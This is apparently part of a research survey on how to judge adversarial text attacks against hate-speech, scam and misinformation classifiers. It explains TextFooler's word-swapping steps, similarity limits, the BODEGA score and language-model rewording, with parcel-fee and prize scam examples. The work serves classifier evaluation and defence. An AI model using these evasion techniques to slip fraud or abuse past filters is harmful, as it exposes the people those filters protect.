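### Ignoring harmless changes and noticing important ones

When Perspective flags "No Muslim deserves to die", it makes the opposite of the error that most attacks look for, because the harm has gone but the decision hasn't changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both errors for a classifier $f$ that labels $x$ correctly. In a sensitivity error, a change no larger than $\epsilon$ alters the decision, on the assumption that it leaves the correct label alone. An invariance error satisfies three conditions:

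$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x') \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ gives the true label, and $\bot$ marks inputs that people can't label. For a misuse classifier, the error is a false alarm if the edit removed the harm, and a missed harm if the edit added harm to a harmless text. An evaluator who starts only from harmful seed inputs will never find missed harms of this kind.

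The usual way to make a classifier robust is to train it to ignore every change up to some size $\epsilon$. This works if the distance measure puts every input with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Levenshtein distance doesn't do this, since it puts "now valid" closer to "not valid" than "film" to "movie".

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different label. A classifier that keeps the same output only for changes smaller than $\epsilon^*(x)$ may still misclassify $x$ after a larger change that does not affect the label, such as replacing "film" with "movie". If it keeps the same output for larger changes too, it will miss the one that altered the label. No size limit $\epsilon$ avoids both errors when a change that preserves the label is larger than one that alters it.

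A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. With one example of each class and a measure that always agreed with the labels, anyone could label new inputs perfectly by copying the nearest example's label. A numerical limit on similarity therefore can't guarantee in general that the label has stayed the same.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on pictures of handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a certain limit. The researchers altered images by hand within that limit, often turning one digit into another. On these images, the classifier agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time.

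Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same effect in text. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to give the same answer when words were replaced with synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but replacing one word with its opposite now left the model's answer wrongly unchanged in 63% of cases, up from 57%. When they trained it on both kinds of swap, the rates were 26% for synonyms and 34% for opposites. Both are better than after ordinary training, so the trade-off is not a reason to give up on robustness, although the balanced model lost more than half of the improvement against synonyms. The researchers also tried comments labelled for toxicity, but adding toxic words succeeded almost every time and they found no trade-off worth measuring, so their evidence comes from tasks with no attacker.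 A developer who trains a hate speech filter to ignore respellings and synonyms should still check that it responds to words that reverse a sentence's meaning, such as "not".

### When people disagree about the label

HateCheck includes only texts with a clear label. Five annotators labelled each text, and Röttger and colleagues removed those where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also left out humour, because whether people find a joke hateful depends largely on their values. These exclusions make the test results easy to interpret, but moderators also have to decide about posts that such a test would exclude.

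Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of targeted communities about posts with slurs that some of them have reclaimed. Twenty-one people completed the task, each for one of three slurs. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. For some posts, annotators' decisions to report also depended on whether they imagined the author as a member of the group. Chance and colleagues recruited a small sample through networks for AI researchers, so the results can't show what these communities think in general. But they suggest that choosing annotators from the targeted group won't necessarily produce a single correct label.

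*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists missing context, slang and other difficult language, and annotators' own beliefs and values as reasons annotators disagree. An evaluator can supply the missing context and choose annotators who know the slang, but neither step will make people with different values agree.

Policies also differ in what they ban. HateXplain is a dataset of posts that annotators sorted into hateful, offensive and normal, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6% of their disagreement was between hateful and offensive. These disagreements determine whether a post breaks a policy that bans only hate speech, but they don't matter if the policy bans both. The classifiers' accuracy was over 22 percentage points lower on posts where the annotators disagreed than on the rest. But that accuracy measures agreement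 with a contested label, so classifier errors may not explain the whole drop.

When annotators disagree about a post's label, an evaluator can't simply check whether an altered version has kept it. A majority vote gives every text a label, but another panel may choose a different one. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post harmful. A random panel of five will have a harmful majority about 68% of the time, so two panels will reach opposite verdicts on the same unaltered post about 43% of the time. An evaluator who has one panel label the seed inputs and another label the altered versions could mistake this disagreement for an effect of the attack. The evaluator could estimate how often the verdict changes by chance by having the second panel also label some unaltered seed inputs.

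Another solution is to count only clear cases. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for a picture only if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on it. A test of a misuse classifier could apply a similar threshold to both the original and altered versions of a text, and report pairs that miss it as undetermined. This gives "the label is preserved" a definite meaning, but it leaves out the borderline posts on which classifiers may do worst.

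A third approach compares how annotators' opinions divide on the original and altered text. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates agreed and disputed items separately and keeps the full distribution of labels instead of reducing it to a majority. If 60% of a large group call the seed input harmful and 59% call the altered version harmful, opinion has barely changed. A classifier that blocks one and passes the other is inconsistent, but it would be wrong to report this as missed harm, because the annotators never agreed that either version was harmful.

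### Does the translation standard carry over?

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) developed an exact standard of meaning preservation for machine translation. An attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. Judges rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 (completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially equal meanings, and both sentences are well-formed). A 3 means that the key information is the same but details differ.

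The standard combines two numbers between 0 and 1. The similarity of the original and altered inputs is $s_{\mathrm{src}}$, and $d_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the relative loss of quality in the translation. An attack succeeds if

$$S = s_{\mathrm{src}} + d_{\mathrm{tgt}} > 1,$$

which means that it has damaged the translation more than the input. If it costs 0.2 of the input's similarity and 0.5 of the translation's quality, then $S = 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$.

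Michel and colleagues suggest that classification could use the same formula with an all-or-nothing loss and an adjusted threshold. The threshold needs adjusting because, when the classifier's decision flips from right to wrong, $d_{\mathrm{tgt}} = 1$ and $S = s_{\mathrm{src}} + 1$, which exceeds 1 for any input at all similar to the original. To exclude nonsense, an evaluator has to require $S \ge 1 + \tau$ for some minimum similarity $\tau$. This is the same as requiring $s_{\mathrm{src}} \ge \tau$, so the formula reduces to a limit on similarity.

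A more basic difference between translation and misuse classification is that a good translation depends mainly on what the source sentence means, so inputs with the same meaning should get equivalent translations. A misuse label can also depend on who wrote the text, who sends it and what the policy prohibits. A fraudster can change all the key information in a message and still commit the same fraud. Preserving meaning is therefore useful evidence when the policy concerns only content, and essential when the attacker has to deliver one particular message. Other cases need a standard based on the policy and the reader.

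### A working definition

Given a policy $P$, a payload, an intended reader and a context $c$ that the attacker can bring about, an altered text $x'$ is an evasion if it meets four conditions:

1. The attacker can really send it.
2. The classifier passes it.
3. Judges who apply $P$ in context $c$ agree, to a level fixed in advance, that it is harmful.
4. The intended reader can still get the payload from it.

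The evaluator adds the requirement to preserve meaning only if the attacker needs that particular message to arrive. If the label is too disputed to meet the third condition, the result is undetermined.

A fraudster who has no parcel writes this notice: "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the 2-dollar fee through the link below by Friday, or we will return it." The policy prohibits requests for money under a false pretext. The payload is a false belief that leads the reader to pay. The intended reader knows only English and never sees the original. In this example, the fraudster can send all four versions in the table, and the classifier lets each one through.

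| Altered version | Same meaning? | Still harmful? | Payload kept? | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are holding a parcel for you. Please pay 2 dollars through the link below by Friday, or it goes back to the sender." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Your library card has expired. Renew it for 2 dollars through the link below by Friday." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Beware of messages that say 'Your parcel is on hold. Pay the 2-dollar fee.' They are a scam." | No | No | No | No |
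| A faithful translation into Finnish | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The library notice would fail any test of meaning preservation, but the fraudster can use it just as well if the reader has a library card. The classifier correctly passes the warning, even though it repeats much of the original wording. The Finnish version would be an evasion if the intended reader knew Finnish.

Context can also change the label even if the text stays the same. If a delivery company really is holding a parcel and charges a 2-dollar fee, it could send the original notice word for word without breaking the policy. Judges therefore need to know who the sender is, and a classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two notices.

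## Rewording under automatic similarity limits

Human judges can check a few hundred texts against the four conditions for an evasion, but an attack program may try hundreds of versions of a single message before one gets past the classifier. Its developers therefore usually replace the judges with a similarity score and reject any version that scores below a minimum. The success rate they report then depends on how well the score measures similarity in meaning and how high they set the minimum.

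### Characters, words and sentences

Changing single characters, such as writing "prze" for "prize", leaves nearly all of a text in place, and the meaning survives as long as readers can correct the misspellings. Replacing words with near-synonyms can keep the spelling and grammar intact, but a synonym for one sense of a word may be wrong in context. Rewording whole sentences can give the most natural result, because the grammar can change along with the words. It also changes the most characters, and how much of the meaning survives depends on how well the person or program rewords the text.

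In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) compared programs of all three kinds. They trained misinformation classifiers for four tasks: recognising articles from heavily partisan news sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start from a rumour. The table gives results for the propaganda task, averaged over four classifiers. The meaning and character scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no difference from the original. They cover only texts that changed a classifier's decision.

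| Program | What it changes | Decisions changed | Meaning score | Character score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences | 54% | 0.38 | 0.48 |

DeepWordBug kept the most meaning but rarely changed a decision. SCPN's low score for meaning is weak evidence about rewording in general, because SCPN is a paraphrasing model from 2018 and later models reword far better. It also submitted only about 12 versions of each sentence and didn't use the classifier's outputs, while BERT-Attack averaged 76 queries. The percentages of changed decisions also include harmless sentences that the classifier newly flagged, which aren't evasions.

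### How TextFooler rewrites a film review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, one of the word-swapping programs that Chen and colleagues later tested on hate speech. It relies on embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes for words or texts so that similar meanings get similar vectors. Programs usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

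$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled a film review as negative. TextFooler then works through these steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and notes how far the classifier's score for "negative" falls. If the score drops from 0.98 to 0.70 without the word "contrived", that word has an influence of 0.28.
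2. It skips very common words such as "the" and starts with the most influential of the rest. For that word, it looks up the 50 closest words in a set of embeddings built to put synonyms together and opposites apart.
3. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, so that a noun can only replace a noun.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the review and drops those that lower the similarity of the sentence embeddings too much.
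5. If any version left over changes the classifier's label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the review reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's output, although a reader would still recognise the review as negative.

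TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. When it picked words at random instead of by influence, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence check in step 4 had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%. The first step requires the classifier's score, so an attacker who sees only its decisions can't rank words this way.

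The accuracy of one test classifier, which detected fake news, fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. But Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake and much harder to make it label fake articles as real. Someone who spreads fake news benefits only when fake articles are labeled as real, so the fall in accuracy overstates the danger.

Jin and colleagues also had people check 100 altered film reviews. The labels people gave the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. People also rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. But the program made mistakes. In a sentence from another task, it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", using a synonym for the wrong sense of "show".

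### What the measures miss

A similarity score can reject "testify" only if it accounts for the rest of the sentence. The table lists the measures that attack programs and evaluators commonly use.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Counts changed characters | A short word that reverses the meaning |
| Cosine similarity of word embeddings | Compares the old word's vector with the new one's | Whether the new word has the right sense in this sentence |
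| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | Compares one vector for each whole text | A changed detail in a long text |
| BERTScore | Matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, using vectors that depend on context | A wrong name or number whose vector is close to the right one |
| BLEURT | Predicts how similar people would find two sentences, after training on human ratings | One reversed sentence in a long text, if the program averages over sentences |
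| Perplexity | Measures how improbable a text is under a language model | Fluent text with a different meaning |
| Grammar checker | Applies rules about correct usage | Correct text with a different meaning |

The last two measures don't compare meanings, so programs use them alongside a similarity score. Przybyła and colleagues tried several measures of meaning, including BERTScore and BLEURT, and found no decisive evidence that any one was better than the others.

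*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) shows how far sentence similarity can diverge from human judgement. The researchers ran four word-swapping programs against BERT, then showed crowd workers fragments of about eleven words with one swap highlighted. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree", the workers rated how strongly they agreed that the swap preserved the fragment's meaning. The success rates below are for a classifier that sorts news by topic.

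| Program | Where replacements come from | Minimum sentence similarity | Success rate | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby word embeddings | 0.878 | 85.0% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | A dictionary of synonyms | None | 65.0% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | A language model | 0.2 | 79.4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | A language model | 0.936 | 14.3% | 1.85 | 3% |

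BAE set the strictest limit on sentence similarity but got the lowest ratings. Like BERT-Attack, it uses a language model to find words that fit a gap in the text, and "terrible" fits a gap in a film review as well as "wonderful". People can also confuse fit with meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that swapping "good" for "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues had to add an explanation and an example to the instructions.

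They then estimated how many successful attacks consisted entirely of acceptable swaps. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful texts with $i$ swaps, and $q$ is the chance that a single swap is acceptable, the estimate is

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With TextFooler's $q = 0.24$, a text with two swaps has a chance of about 6%, and a text with three has a chance of about 1.4%. Across all successful texts, the estimate was around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

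These estimates are rough because they treat the swaps in a text as independent and reject a whole text for one poor swap. They also measure changes in meaning rather than changes in the correct label. If "striker" became "goalkeeper" in a news item, the item would count as a failure, but it would still be about sport, and a classifier that labelled it business would still be wrong. The 4% is therefore consistent with the 92% agreement on labels that Jin and colleagues found.

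The embeddings and scores in these experiments date from 2016 to 2020. Newer ones may track meaning better, so the error rates don't apply to them. An evaluator who adopts a newer measure would still have to check it against human ratings before choosing a minimum similarity score.

### Raising the minimum

Morris and colleagues made such a check and measured how it affected the success rate. They began with the output of TextFooler and GeneticAttack, a program that combines the most promising versions of a text over many rounds. Crowd workers saw each original next to its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the meaning had survived. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4.

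That is much less favourable than the 0.91 out of 1 that Jin and colleagues reported. Morris and colleagues blame the wording of the earlier question. People asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes if the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because Jin and colleagues' judges rated attacks on an older and weaker type of classifier than BERT, and TextFooler could fool the older type with slightly fewer changes.

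A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" or "an" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which the checker found 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

To find better limits, Morris and colleagues asked workers which word swaps would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and set the minimum similarity between words at 0.9. The minimum in their tests of TextFooler had been 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. With the new word limit, they generated texts at five minimums for sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any version with new grammatical errors. They did not change TextFooler's search method.

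The table gives the attack success rate against BERT on film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The last three rows show the rate when Morris and colleagues removed one of the new limits and kept the other two.

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three new limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
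| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| No sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| No word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

With all three limits, the average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes. On Yelp it was 3.94, still just below the minimum. The altered reviews also became harder to spot. Workers asked whether a Rotten Tomatoes review was real or computer-altered were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% and closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

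The word limit made the most difference. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than under TextFooler's original limits, even though the 0.98 minimum for sentences still applied. Removing the word limit had less effect on Yelp and the least on Rotten Tomatoes. IMDB reviews average 215 words, Yelp reviews 152 and Rotten Tomatoes reviews 20. Swapping one word probably changes the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one, so the same minimum is more lenient for long texts. The three datasets also differ in other ways, but a sentence limit that suits emails may not suit short posts when an evaluator tests a classifier on both.

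The 0.98 can't be compared directly with TextFooler's 0.878 either, because Morris and colleagues computed it with a different sentence encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. Two encoders can give the same pair of sentences different scores.

Strict limits also exclude some good rewordings. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most people would probably accept, but it found no successful rewording of that review under the new limits. Hauser and colleagues make the same objection, because their workers accepted some swaps with a word similarity well below 0.9. The 13.9% on IMDB is therefore the success rate of one search under one set of limits. A person working without those limits could probably find acceptable evasions for many more of those reviews.

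The experiment also showed that TextFooler's lead over GeneticAttack in reported success rates came from looser constraints and not from a better search. Jin and colleagues had reported the higher rate for TextFooler, but GeneticAttack required a word similarity of 0.75, which excludes many swaps that TextFooler's 0.5 allowed. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's limits on Rotten Tomatoes, GeneticAttack succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler on 91.1%. GeneticAttack was also slightly ahead under the strict limits. However, TextFooler's search needed far fewer queries, with an average of 77 under its own limits against GeneticAttack's 3,226.

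### Comparing with the original text

A limit also depends on which two texts the program compares. Consider an advertisement that changes one word at a time:

1. "Ring today for a free phone."
2. "Ring today for a free tablet."
3. "Ring today for a cheap tablet."
4. "Write today for a cheap tablet."

Each version is close to the one before it, but the last differs from the first in product, price and way to respond. A program that compares each version only with the previous one could accept every step.

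The possible drift follows from the geometry of cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18.2 degrees between two vectors. If three steps all turn the vector in the same direction, the angles add up:

$$\cos(3 \arccos 0.95) \approx \cos 54.6^\circ \approx 0.58.$$

A text can therefore pass a minimum of 0.95 three times and, in the worst case, end up with a similarity of 0.58 to the original. If each step instead turned the vector at right angles to the drift so far, the similarity would be $0.95^3$, or about 0.86. At TextFooler's minimum of 0.878, three steps in the same direction could reduce the similarity to about 0.07.

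Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler compares each candidate with the original text, but the algorithm printed in their paper compares it with the current, already altered version. The algorithm uses the original only for the final choice among successful candidates. Hauser and colleagues measured how much this difference affects how well BERT resists the attack.

| Sentence check | Attack success on news topics | Attack success on Yelp |
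|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| At least 0.878, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| At least 0.878, against the original | 24.95% | 49.2% |

Requiring a minimum similarity to the previous version of the text had almost no effect. Applying the same minimum to the original text removed more than two thirds of the successful attacks on news and almost half of those on Yelp. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper, or preferably the code, shows which texts the program compared.

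### The BODEGA score

Even a limit that applies to the original text requires someone to choose a number. Przybyła and colleagues doubt that any fixed minimum could guarantee an unchanged label in a matter as subtle as credibility. Their benchmark, BODEGA, has no minimum and instead gives each altered text $x'$ a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}.$$

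Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. BLEURT measures semantic similarity. Character similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. If an altered text changes the decision and has a semantic similarity of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.9, it scores $1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with failures counting as 0.

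The benchmark can also restrict the test to harmful texts that the classifier had caught, which is the case that matters for evasion. With this restriction, the best score against BERT fell from 0.53 to 0.41 for refuted claims but rose from 0.20 to 0.39 for rumours. Newer and larger classifiers weren't always harder to fool. For refuted claims, the best attack scored 0.52 against a seven-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma from 2024, compared with 0.41 against BERT.

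BLEURT compares single sentences, so for longer texts BODEGA pairs up the sentences and averages their scores. If one sentence in ten drops to 0.2 and the other nine stay at 1, the average is still 0.92, even if the altered sentence was the only one that mattered. One sentence may well not matter in a long partisan article, because the rest still makes the same case, but in a short scam it could contain the payment instructions.

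Przybyła and colleagues read 80 altered texts, the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores from each task. About 17% had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply, including 8 of the 20 rumour texts, 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts and none of the propaganda sentences. In one fact-checking example, the program had changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987. This one-character change made the claim false, so the classifier's new label was correct. These were the highest-scoring texts from a strong attack on the weakest classifier, so they don't show how often lower-scoring texts lose their meaning.

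The factor for character similarity is harder to justify, because a spammer has no reason to care how many characters change. Suppose a spammer rewords a whole message, giving it a semantic similarity of 0.9 but a character similarity of only 0.4. The score is 0.36, half that of the example above, although the new message preserves the meaning better.

Przybyła and colleagues include the factor partly to credit misspellings that a reader may overlook but that might lower the score on a measure of meaning. It also suits an attacker who must keep particular wording, such as a slogan or a quotation, but for other attackers it mainly rewards small edits. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal score would weight the factors differently for each kind of text, and that finding the weights would require a study with human annotators.

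### High scores without the meaning

An attack program designed to get a high BODEGA score will also exploit whatever the score doesn't measure. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry in a competition that ranked attacks by this score. The team combined and modified existing word-swapping programs and raised the best score against BERT on the fact-checking task from 0.53 to 0.80. Their submitted texts had an average semantic similarity between 0.68 and 0.86, depending on the task and method, but human annotators found that only 11% of the texts had kept their meaning.

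Lewoniewski and colleagues then examined a sample of individual changes. About half introduced false information, as when a "professional athlete" became a "professional maid". About a quarter negated the original statement, and only about 15% fully preserved its meaning. One negation turned the false claim "Grease did not have a soundtrack" into the true claim "Grease did include a soundtrack", so a fact-checking classifier should change its verdict. BODEGA would count that change as a successful attack and still give it credit for the many characters the two sentences share.

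Lewoniewski and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. BLEURT may be less sensitive than people to small changes, and it averages over sentences while the annotators judged each text as a whole. The texts contained six sentences on average, so they argue that most of a text's meaning usually survived even when one sentence had changed. This argument is reasonable for a long news article but doesn't apply to a one-sentence claim, because the altered sentence is the whole message.

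### Rewriting by language models

Language models can reword a phrase or a whole sentence at once, which avoids some of the mistakes that come from replacing one word at a time. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) tested this with TREPAT, a program that asks a language model to reword each part of a text. The simple version submits the rewordings as they are. The full version breaks them into small changes and applies only as many as it needs to change the classifier's decision. Each attack could make at most 50 queries per text, on the assumption that social networks would block an account that submitted many more.

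The table compares both versions with BERT-Attack on propaganda sentences, using BERT as the classifier. The last column is the share of changed decisions multiplied by the average semantic similarity, and it leaves out character similarity.

| Program | Decisions changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Score without characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
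| TREPAT, small changes | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| TREPAT, whole rewordings | 56.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Whole rewordings have the lowest BODEGA score of the three but the highest score once character similarity is left out. An evaluator who looked only at the BODEGA score could conclude that rewording is the least serious threat, even though it changed the most decisions. The low semantic similarity is still a reason for caution, because a reworded sentence may no longer use the propaganda technique that the classifier was meant to detect, and neither score measures how often that happened.

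On longer texts, rewording scored higher than BERT-Attack even when the score included character similarity. Whole rewordings scored 0.38 on fact-checking, against 0.23 for BERT-Attack. On news articles, which averaged about 700 words, they scored 0.26 and BERT-Attack scored zero because it used up its 50 queries before it had identified the important words. One of the two TREPAT versions had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of four tasks and four classifiers.

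Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival program for each task and classifier, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning in 64% of propaganda cases and 75% of partisan news cases. Neither TREPAT version had a higher BLEURT score than BERT-Attack on the propaganda sentences in the table, so BLEURT scores may understate how well the rewordings preserve meaning, although the linguists' comparison covered other classifiers too. Their preference for TREPAT was weaker on naturalness, and on fact-checking they preferred the rival in 60% of cases. The comparison was also relative, so the version judged closer to the original may still not preserve its meaning.

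Przybyła and colleagues used relatively small models from 2024, the largest with nine billion parameters, and assumed that the attacker could see the classifier's score after each query. They noticed that the models often replaced crude or toxic language with euphemisms. In a test of a hate speech filter, such a rewording could remove the abuse itself, so the filter would be right to let the text through.

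## Whether human readers notice the change

A fake review or phishing email has to look genuine as well as carry its message, so its wording can't seem odd to readers. Similarity scores don't measure oddness, and the most direct way to measure it is to ask people.

### Suspicion, detectability and grammar

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call a text natural if readers believe a person wrote it, and they measure this in several ways. Suspicion is the share of texts that readers think a computer has altered. Detectability is the share of changed words that readers can identify. Grammaticality concerns the errors readers find, either in the altered text alone or compared with the original. They also measure how clear the meaning is, because a muddled text may look altered even if every sentence is grammatical.

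A text can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, suppose an attack program changes the sentence "Reply YES by Friday to claim your prize." The answers below are plausible guesses about a typical reader.

| Altered version | Correct English? | Suspicious? | Can readers find the changed word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply YES by Friday too claim your prize." | No | Probably not, since people often make this mistake | Yes |
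| "Reply YES by Friday to allege your prize." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Reply YES by Monday to claim your prize." | Yes | No | No |

The Monday version is perfectly natural but gives a different deadline, so naturalness doesn't guarantee that the meaning has survived.

### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the others through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. Nine word-level attack programs had altered film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp until a small language model, DistilBERT, mislabelled them as positive or negative. No text had more than 50 words. The questionnaire had three parts:

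1. Readers saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who chose the computer also marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four more altered texts, were told how many words the program had changed in each, and picked that many.
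3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the program had added grammar errors and how much of the meaning remained.

Readers gave 71.86% of the altered texts the label recorded in the dataset, compared with 88.78% of the originals. They suspected that 60.33% of the altered texts had been changed, but also 21.43% of the originals. Since they saw equal numbers of each, they correctly judged whether a text had been altered about 69% of the time, almost exactly the rate Morris and colleagues found in their smaller test of TextFooler.

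When readers knew how many words the program had changed, they picked out 52.38% of them. Picking the same number of words at random would have found between a fifth and a quarter on average, because that was the average share of words changed in these texts, so readers did a little more than twice as well as chance. Without knowing the number, they found 45.28%, but only readers who already suspected a text answered that question, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

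### Allowing for ordinary errors

Readers disagreed with the dataset's labels on 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. On the originals, some readers presumably misread a review or clicked the wrong answer, and some of the recorded labels may be debatable.

Turning those 17 points into a number of spoiled texts requires an assumption about what the edits did. Suppose they reversed the apparent opinion in a share $d$ of the texts, and readers made ordinary errors as often as before. The share of texts that received the recorded label would then be

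$$(1-d) \times 0.8878 + d \times 0.1122.$$

Setting this equal to 0.7186 gives $d \approx 0.22$, so the edits would have reversed the opinion in about 22% of the reviews, fewer than the 28% that readers labelled differently. If the edits instead made some reviews so unclear that readers had to guess, half of those guesses would be right, so about 44% of the reviews would have to be unclear to produce the same result. The 28% is therefore higher than the share of reviews that readers mislabelled because of the edits, but it may be lower than the share that stopped conveying an opinion.

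### Differences between attack programs

The nine programs differ widely, which the averages don't show. In the table, the figures for changed words cover those that readers found when they knew how many there were, and the scores for clarity and preserved meaning run from 1 to 4. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, which improves a text over many rounds, as do IGA and PSO. CLARE uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words. Kuleshov is named after its first author.

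| Program | Recorded label given | Suspected | Changed words found | New grammar errors | Clarity | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
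| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – | 3.44 | – |

Readers labelled IGA's texts about as accurately as the originals, but they suspected that well over half had been altered. CLARE's texts were fairly clear and had the fewest new grammar errors, yet readers gave them the recorded label only slightly more often than chance. A likely reason is that CLARE often produced a fluent review with the opposite opinion, a known risk when a language model chooses the replacements. Guessing is a less likely reason, given the clarity scores.

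Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, and those texts were less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the recorded label, perhaps because one badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review. It also had no effect on the share of changed words that readers found.

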